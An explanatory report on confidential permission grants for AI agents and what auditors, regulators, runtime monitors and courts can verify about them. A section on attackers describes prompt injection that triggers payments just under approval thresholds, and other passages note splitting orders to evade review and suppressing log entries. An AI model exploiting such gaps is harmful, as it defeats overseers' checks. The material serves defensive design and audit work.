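# Confidential permission grants for AI agents and who outside can check them

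## What is a permission grant for an AI agent, and who handles it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal someone has set by acting on outside services, such as by reading a calendar, querying a database or buying a ticket. A company that lets an agent into a customer's account wants evidence that the customer agreed. That evidence is a permission grant, or grant, which is a signed or recorded statement of what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.

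Permission grants are older than AI agents. A user issues one by letting a calendar application scan their appointments, a comparison South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They add that agents call for more care because they are autonomous and far more capable. A calendar application does the same few things every day, but an agent chooses its own steps, and two routes to the same goal can touch quite different data. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore distinguish several related terms. *Authority* is everything a party may reach or bring about, and a *permission* covers one specific operation. A *grant* passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An *approval* is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step.

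### What a grant contains

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to book her flight to a conference on her employer's account. A complete grant for that errand would have these entries:

| Entry | In this example |
|---|---|
| Principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) | The employer, through the engineer |
| Agent | The assistant's identifier, perhaps with the model and its version |
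| Permitted actions | Search for flights and buy one ticket on one booking service |
| Limits | At most €900, economy class |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 |
| Conditions on passing authority to another agent | A second agent may choose the seat but may not pay |
| Signature of the issuer (the party that creates the grant and often keeps the full text) | The employer's login system |

The conditions on passing authority exist because agents hand work to other agents. This creates a delegation chain, the sequence of grants that passes authority from the principal through one or more agents. Reece (2026) sets out requirements for these chains in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Each step may narrow the authority but never widen it. A grant should also be able to require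 a human decision at the moment of execution for certain actions, such as a payment above some threshold.

No widely used format holds all of this. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a record for every hand-over from one agent to the next. The record identifies both agents and gives the time of the hand-over, and the issuer signs it, preferably together with the agent that delegates. In the draft's example, agent A lets agent B check the inventory for item 123 and do nothing else. The record can also include a machine-readable policy with the exact limits, which an auditor would most want, but this field is optional.

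### Who receives what today

Grants usually use OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the screens where you allow an application to use your account. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, builds on a stricter revision, OAuth 2.1. How MCP handles grants matters because so many developers use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month.

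In OAuth, the issuer is an authorization server. Under the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this server deals with the user where necessary and issues an access token, a string that represents the decision to allow access. The agent attaches the token to its requests. The token's scope is a list of short labels for what the holder may do, such as "email profile phone address". A token can also contain named fields called claims, including "act", which identifies the acting agent, and "sub", which identifies the person it acts for. These definitions come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the internet standard on trading one token for another.

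For the flight, the employer's login system checks company policy and issues a token. It has a good deal of information about the permission but may have very little about its use. In MCP's enterprise-managed authorization, the login system issues the grant but never handles the agent's traffic, according to MLOps Community.

The agent doesn't need to understand the access token it holds. Jones and colleagues treat the token as opaque to the program that carries it, even when the format is readable. The message that delivers the token usually includes its lifetime (sixty seconds in one of their examples). It must also include the scope if the issuer allowed something other than what the agent requested.

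Next the request passes through intermediaries. In MCP, the agent's software often goes through a gateway to call an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the request type and tool name in the headers of every web request, so that a gateway can route the request without opening its body. This is convenient for operators, as the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out, but it also lets a gateway's operator see the name of the tool the agent is calling, such as "book_flight", no matter how well the issuer has protected the token.

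The MCP server receives the token and all the details of the booking, but the relying party here, which decides whether to honour the request, is the booking service. The server has to send it a second request, and MCP has not fully standardized how the server authenticates itself there. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops a widely used login standard, notes that this step often relies on custom code. The booking service may therefore receive a general-purpose key that belongs to the MCP server's operator, a token in the engineer's name, or a better credential.

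A better method exists on paper, in which the MCP server sends its token to the issuer and exchanges it for a new one that suits the booking service and identifies both the engineer and the agent. The new token can also list earlier agents, nested inside the "act" claim. Jones and colleagues give an example in which a service receives a user's token that names a second service as the current actor and a third as the previous one. The recipient must not use earlier actors when it decides on access. They are included only as history, which the issuer alone writes, without any proof from the agents concerned.

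Even this token records only part of the grant. The "act" claim identifies the actors but not the limits that applied at each hand-over, a gap Liu and colleagues want to fill. The €900 ceiling stays in the issuer's files or the agent's instructions unless the booking service has defined a scope for it.

### What an issuer can hide, and from whom

Nobody in the process described so far has tried to keep anything secret. An issuer can hide the content of a grant, the identity of its parties, or the fact that the grant exists. In practice, hiding one of these doesn't always hide the others.

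If the grant's content is hidden, the booking service knows that a grant exists and perhaps who issued it, but not the ceiling or the expiry date. The draft by Liu and colleagues includes a mild version of this, a field with an opaque reference to the principal's original consent. The consent record is stored elsewhere, and anyone reading the token needs help from whoever keeps the record to see it.

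*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with the identities of the actors. The next recipient sees the full chain of actors, a selection from it, only the current actor, or no actor at all. In one example, a merger review goes from market intelligence through product strategy, internal lawyers and antitrust counsel to the chief executive. The company may forbid the people in the middle to learn who else contributed, while the chief executive may need a fuller picture before approving the deal. The issuer processes every hand-over and can retain the whole chain, so no actor is hidden from it.

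Under the same proposal, the existence of a grant can be hidden. A recipient that gets a selection from the chain must not draw conclusions about the chain's length, so it cannot tell whether there was another hand-over in between. This is the hardest case for an outside checker, because it is difficult to ask for a document that nobody has reason to suspect exists. If a document only has blacked-out lines, the checker can at least ask for it. An outside checker here is an auditor, regulator, monitor or court that is not a party to the transaction but must judge whether it was authorized.

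OAuth already has two ways to keep the agent and the intermediaries from reading a grant. The issuer can encrypt the token to its intended recipient, which Jones and colleagues require wherever the issuer wants to withhold information from the party that carries the token. The relying party then decrypts the token and reads everything in it. Alternatively, the issuer can hand out an opaque token, a string that means nothing outside the issuer's own database. The relying party sends the string back to the issuer, which looks it up and returns the details. Reece objects that the issuing organisation learns from every lookup when and where someone is using its agent's authority.

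Prasad and colleagues point out that both the carrier and the recipient can read a token that is signed but not encrypted, so the issuer cannot include a name for the recipient that the carrier is not supposed to learn.

Hiding the grant from the relying party too is a larger step, because the relying party still has to decide whether to honour the request. It might rely on selective disclosure, which lets it read some parts of a signed record while the rest stays hidden, or on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. South sees promise in both but says that integrating them with existing identity standards and regulation is a significant challenge.

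The two degrees of hiding affect whom an auditor can ask about a grant. With an encrypted token, the booking service has read the grant, and with an opaque one, it has at least received the issuer's answer, so the auditor can ask the booking service. If the booking service could never read the grant, only the issuer may have the full text. In the flight example, the issuer is the employer's own login system, so the auditor would depend on a record kept by the company under audit.

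### Why the record is often missing anyway

Many organisations cannot say who authorized an agent's action, even when nobody has hidden anything. Services often log a call that an agent makes for a user as if the user had made it, and South calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics". The cause is usually impersonation, which Jones and colleagues distinguish from delegation. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, but when an agent impersonates a user, whoever receives the token cannot tell the two apart. The issuer decides which kind of token to issue.

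In the flight example, the booking service's log would then show that the engineer bought a ticket. If she disputed the purchase, no one could tell from the log whether the buyer was the engineer, her agent, or the second agent, which was only meant to choose a seat. South and colleagues argue that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has the permissions it needs. A log like this one doesn't meet the first requirement, because it doesn't show whether an AI agent was involved.

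Agents that click through web pages in a browser bypass the token system altogether, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. Reece goes further, arguing that when an agent runs with the principal's own credentials, no document can establish that someone other than the agent approved its actions.

Names also get lost between the MCP server and the service behind it. A software vendor's guide, Stacklok's *MCP server authorization for downstream access*, describes two ways this happens. If the server uses one shared account for everybody, the service can record only that account. If the server forwards the user's own token, the service receives the user's identity but no sign that the request came through a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) also warns that forwarding may cause logs to attribute the request to the wrong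 source. The protocol's current specification (2026) requires servers to check that a token was issued specifically for them, so a compliant server will reject a forwarded token. This check doesn't prevent a server from using a shared account.

MCP does not make up for this with its own log. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* describes logging in MCP as an optional debugging aid and finds no lasting record of which person triggered a tool call. AuthZed says a gateway does not solve the problem either, because it misses tools that run on the user's own machine and strips out the person's identity. AuthZed sells authorization software, so it has an interest in making these claims. But in their March 2026 roadmap post, the protocol's maintainers had already put audit trails first in their list of problems that companies run into (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

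Their July release deprecated MCP's built-in logging feature and directed developers to outside tools, chiefly OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. It also standardized the names of the fields that let an operator follow one call across several systems. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, written in September 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Duraphe credits the release with letting companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but finds that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. His criticism of tracing seems a little harsh given the new field names, though a trace links one call to the next and does not by itself show who permitted the first.

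These problems are being fixed slowly. According to the November 2026 roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) (2026), the protocol's authorization rules were designed for a person who gives consent in a browser, but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent. Existing servers rely on API keys that someone has pasted in. The maintainers are still forming a working group on agent identity and have postponed the next release from December 2026 to the end of March 2027. Outside MCP, McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the "act" claim exists but that no specification defines a consistent way to use it across token types.

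Better tokens would still leave the evidence split across companies. When a request crosses from one company to another, no single organisation observes the entire delegation chain, so, as Reece notes, someone has to reconstruct it afterwards from each company's separate records. Those records do not always identify who is responsible. MCP has let agent software register itself automatically, and South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to any accountable developer or organisation.

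Putting every name and limit into every token and log would provide the traceability an audit needs, but South notes that the same traceability lets services follow a person from one site to the next and build a profile of them. Designers who want to prevent this are proposing to hide more of the grant, even though outsiders can barely audit grants that aren't hidden. Once a grant is hidden, what can each outside checker still verify?

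## Why hide a grant from the parties that carry it?

People who want to hide permission grants cite bargaining, privacy, trade secrets and security as reasons. Each reason concerns harm that a reader of the grant could do, so it matters whether the reader is a seller, a gateway operator or a regulator, since each would use the grant differently.

### The buyer's ceiling

Suppose a buyer's agent may spend up to $200 on a used camera, and the seller's cost is $120. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and splitting the $80 surplus evenly gives a price of $160. A seller who can read the $200 limit in the grant can instead ask for $199 and refuse to go lower. The grant allows that price, and the agent does slightly better by accepting it than by going without the camera, which is its only alternative.

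A seller who can't read the ceiling risks losing the sale by asking too much. Suppose it thinks every ceiling from $120 to $200 is equally likely, and it can name one final price p. It earns p − 120 if the agent accepts, which happens with probability (200 − p) / 80. Its expected profit, (p − 120)(200 − p) / 80, is highest at p = 160. The buyer with the $200 ceiling again pays $160, and keeps $40 only because the seller doesn't know the limit. Secrecy also prevents some sales that would benefit both sides, since half the possible buyers have ceilings below $160 and leave without a camera.

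The argument fails if the seller posts one price for everybody. It also fails if sellers compete. If a second shop can supply the same camera at a cost of $125, neither shop can charge much more than that, whatever the buyer's ceiling. But software can post a different price for each customer. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which personalised prices raised expected profit by an estimated 19 percent over the best uniform price and cut consumers' surplus by 23 percent, although more than 60 percent of customers got a lower price. If such software could read a customer's ceiling, it would not have to estimate the most that customer would pay.

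Whether language models exploit a buyer's price ceiling when they know it depends on the bargaining rules. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain over a single good, with the same model playing buyer and seller. In the shortest version, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When the seller moved first and only the seller knew the exact figures, the seller gained more with all ten models than in a baseline where both sides knew only whether a deal was possible. When the buyer moved first, the same knowledge made no difference to the seller's gain or reduced it with nine of the ten. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sellers who moved first took 68.8 percent of the surplus in the baseline and 97.3 percent when both sides knew everything. In the camera sale, those shares would correspond to prices of about $175 and $198.

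*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite under different rules. Its agents made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint of the two offers once the bid reached the ask. With all five off-the-shelf models, sellers who knew the buyer's limit did worse than the buyers, who knew only a range for the seller's cost. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about 70 percent of the surplus, which would put the camera's price at about $143. The uninformed side tended to open with an offer beyond what the other could accept, while the informed side made a milder first offer and conceded more.

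This softness may not last, because a company can train its sales agent to bargain harder. When the same researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, it pushed prices up, and in one version the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. The training raised prices even when the seller didn't know that limit, so the result is better evidence of the effect of hard bargaining than of the value of knowing the limit. By contrast, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings, one agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike and still bought one for $65, but this was a market among colleagues.

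The best reply to the bargaining argument is that others may be able to infer a spending limit even if the agent hides the figure. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested a model that shopped for headphones on behalf of consumers with limits from $50 to $500. A second model read the conversation and estimated the limit. When the shopping agent had only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each dollar of the intended limit. When the agent had a budget figure and an order to keep it confidential, the limit leaked much less, and the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

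A buyer's bids can also reveal its budget. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller faced three buyers who all opened low. The seller concentrated on the only one who raised its bid and made the deal with that buyer, who had the highest hidden budget. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) finds that buyers reveal what they are willing to pay when they concede quickly. A patient seller could also work out a limit from repeated yes-or-no answers.

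In a model by Xie, secrecy can even prevent a sale. Suppose the buyer's agent values the camera at $250 and must keep a fifth of that value for its principal, which gives the $200 ceiling. The seller's agent must also leave the buyer a fifth, but it estimates the value at $275 and so asks $220. The sale fails even though both agents follow the same rule and the two sides have $80 to share. Proof of the ceiling could have brought the price down. Xie also predicts that principals will give their agents more rigid limits when they face counterparties they can't check.

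These replies weaken the case for hiding a ceiling but don't defeat it. In one scenario from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, a car owner tells an agent to keep a $12,000 minimum secret, and a buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price. The agent's silence doesn't protect the owner if the buyer can read the same figure in the agent's grant. Designers have acted on this point. The open payment protocol described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sends the ceiling to the payment companies but not to the merchant.

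### Diagnoses, clients and plans

A grant describes what someone intends, so it can reveal a secret before the agent has done anything. Permission to move a patient's dialysis appointments reveals the patient's kidney disease. Permission for a law firm's agent to search one company's filings on behalf of a named client reveals both the client and the company it is investigating. *Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026), which proposes a way to check grants without reading them, lists client identities, recipients and patients' diagnoses among the things a grant can expose.

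A grant also contains options that the principal never uses. If it lists every acceptable shop and product, a shoe shop that reads it learns which rival shops and other shoes the principal would accept. AP2 warns that these unused options leak the principal's intentions, and requires the agent to show each recipient only the parts needed for the current purchase.

European law supports limiting what each party can read. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. The recipients of a grant have different purposes, so they need different data. For the dialysis appointment, the clinic needs the patient's name and the treatment. A payment company needs the amount and the payee, and a gateway needs little more than the address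 of the clinic's server. A single document that all of them can read gives most of them data they don't need.

Minimisation also applies to what the grant permits. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) reports the view of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that the choice of databases an agent can reach is fundamental to minimisation. A hospital that gives a scheduling agent access to every patient file goes against this principle even if no outsider can read the grant.

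The privacy argument supports limiting what each recipient can see, but it doesn't support having no readable record. Article 5 of the GDPR also requires the organisation in charge of the data to demonstrate that it complies. Hahn and Alva suggest testing this by checking whether the organisation can reconstruct what data an agent accessed, which tools it called, and why. The GDPR also protects only information about people, so a company that wants to hide a price limit needs a different justification.

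### Which parts of a grant are trade secrets?

Suppose a manufacturer lets its purchasing agent order 40,000 battery cells from either of two named suppliers, at up to $3.10 each, for delivery by March. The finance director must approve any order above $50,000. A supplier who reads this grant learns its rival's name, the highest price it can ask, and roughly when a new product will appear. It also learns that splitting the purchase into orders of $50,000 or less would avoid the finance director's review.

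The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets sets a test with three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act in the United States uses a very similar test. The manufacturer's grant passes in some parts and fails in others, though a court would look closely at the facts:

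| Part of the grant | Likely result under the test |
|---|---|
| Price limit | Usually passes, for as long as it would help a supplier in a negotiation |
| Suppliers and quantities | Often passes, because a combination can be secret even when each supplier is well known |
| Product plan implied by the order | Passes until the company announces the product |
| Approval rule | Sometimes passes, but a common threshold has little value to a competitor |
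| Agent's identifier, expiry and signature | Rarely passes, because secrecy gives them no commercial value |
| Permission labels that the service publishes | Fails, because anyone can look them up |

Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which gives companies a legal reason to hide grants. A manufacturer that sends its full grants through other companies' gateways, unencrypted and without any confidentiality terms, weakens its claim to trade secret protection for every line of the table.

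But the test applies to each part of a grant separately, so it can't justify sealing the whole grant. A price limit also stays protected when a supplier that has signed a confidentiality agreement reads it. And companies sometimes benefit from telling suppliers more. When Erdogan and colleagues had agents barter ten kinds of goods, knowing the other side's exact valuations instead of just their ranking raised total gains for nine of the ten models. With GPT-5.1, they rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum. In their auctions, the same information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. A manufacturer with a complicated shopping list may therefore have good reason to explain its needs, while a company bidding for a single item has less.

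### A target map for attackers

Readable grants help an attacker choose which of a company's agents to target, because they show which agent may pay invoices, up to what amount and until what date. An attacker could pick an agent that reads mail from strangers and can also change a supplier's bank details. They could then send it a message with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, to trigger payments just below the approval threshold. AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

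Each party that reads a grant may also keep a copy. Hasbini points out that the organisation checking a grant is increasingly not the one that issued it, and that courts and governments can compel it to hand over what it holds. They can use national security letters, requests from foreign authorities, or discovery, the duty to produce documents to the other side in a lawsuit. A company that never received the grant's text can't hand it over or have it stolen. Hahn and Alva similarly conclude from the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the delivery company Drizly that limits on collecting and keeping data are a basic security requirement.

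Hiding grants doesn't make any agent safer, though. An attacker who has taken over an agent can find out what it may do by trying different actions. An agent with too much authority is dangerous whether or not anyone can read its grant, and readable grants help a company's own security staff find such agents. Enforced limits do more to contain the damage. AP2 relies on them to cap the loss from a manipulated agent, and its payment companies can enforce a limit because they can read it. If only the issuer has the full text of every grant, the issuer also becomes the most valuable target for attackers.

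### What secrecy costs everyone else

A grant can be evidence against the principal, and the techniques that protect the dialysis patient hide that evidence equally well. Suppose a company authorizes its pricing agent to exchange planned prices with a competitor's agent, which would usually break competition law. The messages look routine to the gateway operator and the prices look plausible to customers, so the grant may be the only document showing that the company ordered the exchange. If no outsider can ever read it, the company can blame a malfunctioning agent, and an investigator will struggle to prove otherwise.

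A careful wrongdoer would keep such an order out of the grant, so open grants would mostly expose careless wrongdoers. But an auditor can still notice an action that no grant covers and ask about it.

Relying parties also have their own money at stake. A merchant who ships a $900 order from an agent with a $200 limit may lose the payment in a dispute. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents the card company Mastercard's view that merchants need assurance that the agent is authorized, card issuers need to tell real purchases from fraud, and everybody needs facts if something goes wrong. AP2 lets a merchant who is unsure bring the user back to confirm.

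Platforms have a similar claim when agents work inside users' accounts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, accept that automated use can overload a service, weaken its fraud detection and expose other people's data, but add that a platform can cite these risks to shut out agents that threaten its business. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met a standard that included explicit authorization, auditability and data minimisation. The proposal treats privacy and checking as requirements that one agent can meet together. It is untested, since they support it only with an economic model and illustrative simulations.

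The relying party often only needs to know whether a request is within the limits. The merchant needs to know that $900 is too much, but not that the limit is $200. But a hotel that takes a booking six months ahead, with a cancellation fee, will also want to know whether the agent may agree to the fee and whether the principal will be bound by it.

### Secrecy from counterparties and secrecy from overseers

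Most arguments for hiding a grant are about counterparties and intermediaries. A counterparty can use the contents against the principal. An intermediary such as a gateway usually doesn't decide what the agent may do, so it has little need to see the contents, and showing them to it creates another place they can leak from. These arguments apply less to a regulator bound to confidentiality.

The bargaining argument doesn't apply to a regulator that isn't buying or selling anything, though it does apply to a health ministry that negotiates drug prices. Trade secret law doesn't prevent disclosure to regulators either. The EU directive preserves rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, and showing a secret to an official who must keep it confidential doesn't end its protection. The company still bears the risk of a leak.

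Privacy is a stronger objection. A patient may not want an official to read about her dialysis, and an asylum lawyer's client may fear the state more than any merchant. Data protection law binds public authorities too. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its rules, an authority's requests for personal data should give reasons, be occasional, and not cover an entire filing system. A regulator who reads the grants behind a suspicious transaction fits that standard much better than one who collects every grant in advance.

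The security argument applies to regulators almost unchanged. Public bodies also suffer breaches, and a duty of confidentiality on a regulator's staff doesn't restrain a thief. If a regulator held copies of every bank's grants, someone who stole them would learn more about what to attack than they could from any single bank's records. The regulator could avoid much of this danger by reading grants where the issuer stores them, one case at a time, and keeping no copies.

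Some designs nevertheless treat an overseer much like a merchant. In Hasbini's design, an auditor receives cryptographic fingerprints, signatures, timestamps and the results of checks against the limits, but not the full permissions or the instructions to the agent. An auditor who needs that text has to use a separate legal route through the company that issued the grant. The risk of leaks justifies limiting how many grants an overseer reads and whether it keeps copies, but it doesn't justify letting the issuer decide whether the overseer can read a grant at all.

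## What do auditors, regulators and monitors need to see, and what can they demand?

The same log entry can record a routine export or a data breach, depending on what the agent's grant allows. Suppose a retailer's log shows that an AI agent exported a file on 48,000 customers to a server outside the company at 02:10 on a Tuesday. The export is routine if the grant lets the agent send this file every month to the firm that prints the retailer's catalogue. But if the agent may only look up one customer at a time to answer questions about orders, the export is a breach, which the GDPR normally requires the retailer to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

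An outside checker therefore has to learn something about the grant, but it doesn't always have to read it. That depends on which of six questions it is trying to answer:

| Question | In the export case | Must the checker read the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: was there a grant before the action? | Did the retailer sign it before Tuesday, or on Wednesday after a complaint? | No |
| Validity: was the grant genuine and unrevoked? | Did the retailer's own system sign it, and had anyone cancelled it? | No |
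| Scope: did the action fall within the grant? | Did the grant allow this file, this recipient and this hour? | No, if a computer can test the limits |
| Completeness: is the set of grants complete? | Is there a second grant, for a data broker, that the retailer hasn't mentioned? | Reading one grant doesn't help |
| Merit: was the grant itself lawful and prudent? | May the printer have customers' purchase histories at all? | Yes |
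| Responsibility: who is answerable? | Who approved the export, and which company answers for it? | The names, but not the limits |

### What a checker can learn without the text

The retailer can prove existence with a commitment, a salted hash that fixes a value now without revealing it, so that anyone can check a later disclosure against it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document. If one character of the document changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The salt is a random string that the program mixes in, because otherwise an outsider could hash likely texts and look for a match. The retailer takes the grant G and a salt s and computes

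c = H(s ‖ G)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings. On Monday it sends c to an independent timestamping service. An auditor who sees the timestamp on Wednesday knows that the retailer had settled on some text before the export. If the retailer later hands over G and s, the auditor can recompute c and would notice any change. Until then, c could just as well be the fingerprint of a lunch menu, so it is worth little without evidence of validity and scope.

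To check validity, the auditor verifies the issuer's signature on c with the issuer's public key. The auditor also needs the grant's status at 02:10 on Tuesday, because the retailer may have suspended the grant that night and restored it since. Revocation takes time to reach every agent in a delegation chain. *Auditing Agents Under NIS2, DORA, and the EU AI Act* (Hasbini, 2026) lists this delay among the things regulators ask about, along with the original authorization and how it narrowed at each hand-over. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every request against a signed grant and blocks requests when its revocation data is older than a set limit.

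Scope is harder to check, because somebody or something has to compare the request with the limits. A party that the checker trusts can read the grant and sign a yes or no, or the retailer can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the text behind c permits this export. Both methods depend on limits that a computer can test. Racioppi allows only a few kinds: a value must equal something, appear on a list, lie within a range, begin with certain characters, or be present or absent. A grant for the catalogue export could name the printer's server, set a maximum of 50,000 records and allow exports between 01:00 and 04:00. The rule "only when the customer would expect it" wouldn't be useful in a grant, because no program can decide that from the request.

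In Hasbini's proposal, every hand-over produces a signed receipt with fourteen fields, including the agent's identity, the scope, the expiry date and a hash of the previous receipt. An auditor can follow the hashes back from the export to the original authorization, and a broken link shows where the evidence stops. The receipts would cover existence, validity, scope and part of responsibility, but they have no field for the principal's reasons. Racioppi's grants do somewhat better here because they can include a declared purpose that the gateway copies into every log entry.

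### Why merit requires a reader

A zero-knowledge proof can establish any precisely worded statement about a hidden grant. A regulator could use this to enforce some legal rules without reading the grant, for example by requiring a proof that the recipient isn't on a sanctions list or that no single payment exceeds €10,000.

But these proofs only cover conditions that the checker thought to test. Suppose the catalogue grant passes tests on the recipient, the size of the file and the hour, but also contains a line that lets the printer keep the data for "product research". An auditor who read that line would probably object to it, but wouldn't have known to ask for a proof that it was absent. The regulator could add a test for this clause afterwards, but the test might miss the same permission in another company's wording.

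A grant's merit also depends on facts outside it. To judge the export, a data protection authority would look at the contract with the printer, what the retailer told its customers, and whether a catalogue needs purchase histories. Applying the GDPR's word "necessary" takes judgment that no list of banned clauses can replace. Prudence also depends on context. Letting an agent spend €2 million on one order is normal for an airline buying fuel but would be reckless for a florist.

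Hasbini accepts a version of this limit, writing that a receipt chain doesn't prove that the processing of personal data had a lawful basis, that the model was correct, or that nobody had compromised the system before it issued the credentials. Racioppi also concedes that a permitted call can still be a bad idea. So someone with a duty to judge the grant has to be able to read its text, though that need not be the merchant, the gateway or the public.

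To work out who is responsible for an agent's action, a checker needs the names in the permission grant, which can be disclosed without revealing the grant's limits. The names alone aren't enough, because responsibility depends on the law and may fall on someone the grant doesn't name. For example, a bank's senior managers can be answerable for an agent whose grants they have never seen.

### An auditor works from a sample

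An auditor usually arrives months after the event and tests a sample. If one export in a hundred violated its grant, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one bad export. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would fall to about 26 percent, and the auditor would need a sample of nearly 3,000 to raise it to 95 percent.

When the evidence is machine-checkable, a program can verify the timestamp, signature and scope proof for every export in the log, so the auditor no longer has to check these by sampling. The auditor can instead spend the available hours reading the text of 300 grants to judge their merit. Hidden grants could therefore improve audits in one respect, provided that the auditor can open any grant selected for the sample. The sample would show very little if the company selected the grants.

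Neither method detects an export that never reached the log. Hasbini objects to ordinary logs because the audited company produces them, so outsiders can't see gaps. Mandato addresses this by routing all tool calls through the gateway and periodically sending fingerprints of the log to an outside timestamping service. Racioppi admits that an operator could still suppress entries before the next fingerprint goes out.

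What an auditor can demand depends on who appointed it. In Britain, section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives the auditor of a company's accounts a right of access at all times to its books, accounts and vouchers, "in whatever form they are held", and lets the auditor require explanations from employees. A grant that authorizes payments seems to fall under this right of access. A security consultant hired by the retailer to certify its agents has only the access that the contract provides, and the retailer can exclude the grants from that access.

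### A regulator compares companies

A regulator investigates individual cases, but it also looks for harm that no single company can see. Suppose twenty savings apps let their agents move a customer's money whenever another bank pays 0.1 percentage points more interest. Each grant is sensible by itself. But if half of a bank's depositors have given such a grant, a small rise in a rival's rate could drain the bank in an afternoon, even though every transfer would be provably within its grant.

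*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), discusses risks of this kind in its study of AI in consumer finance up to 2030 and beyond. It says that agents could in theory keep money moving continuously as they optimise for individual customers, and it warns more generally about herding among firms that rely on similar models. It recommends that the FCA build tools to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, which would require firms to supply timely, structured data.

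For this purpose, the regulator needs grants in a comparable form more than it needs their full text. A count of the grants with a trigger below 0.25 percentage points would show the regulator the danger to the bank without identifying any depositor. But somebody first has to notice that triggers matter, which probably means reading some grants in full. Mills expects that under today's competing private standards, regulators will learn little about agents' activity beyond what the payment schemes and platforms choose to disclose.

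### A monitor decides before the action happens

A runtime monitor is a program, sometimes supervised by a person, that watches an agent's requests and can stop one before it takes effect. The export of 48,000 records may take only a few seconds, which is too little time to consult the issuer's lawyers.

A monitor without access to the grants has to infer from an agent's behaviour whether a request is permitted. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a day and ten of them are breaches. If the monitor wrongly flags one percent of the legitimate requests, staff have to separate at most ten real breaches from about 1,000 false alarms every day. The monthly catalogue export would be a typical false alarm, since it is large, happens at night and goes to an outside server. A reliable yes-or-no answer on whether the export is within the grant's scope would remove that alarm without revealing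 the retailer's reasons or the rest of the grant to the monitor.

Racioppi's gateway reads the grants itself. It permits a request that fits the grant and refuses one that doesn't. If the grant requires confirmation, the gateway passes the request to a person, who sees the relevant clause next to it. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker can't change it with persuasive text. Racioppi plans to measure whether the check delays most calls by less than 5 percent of a tool's typical running time, but has published no measurements yet.

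Even a perfect scope check misses some misuse. An attacker who takes over the agent with the catalogue grant can use all of the grant's authority, and each request will pass. To catch this, the monitor also needs context, such as the fact that the agent already sent this month's file two days ago. Racioppi lets a grant set quotas for this reason. A monitor also doesn't have time to judge a grant's merit, so somebody must read the grant before the agent starts using it.

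### A court hears one dispute

A court has more time and a narrower subject. Suppose the printer sues for an unpaid invoice and the retailer replies that its agent had no authority to order the work. The judge wants to see the text of that one grant and to know what each side told the other. In many legal systems, an agent who exceeded its instructions can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority, or if the principal approved the act afterwards. An answer on whether the grant covered the order is therefore important evidence but may not decide the case.

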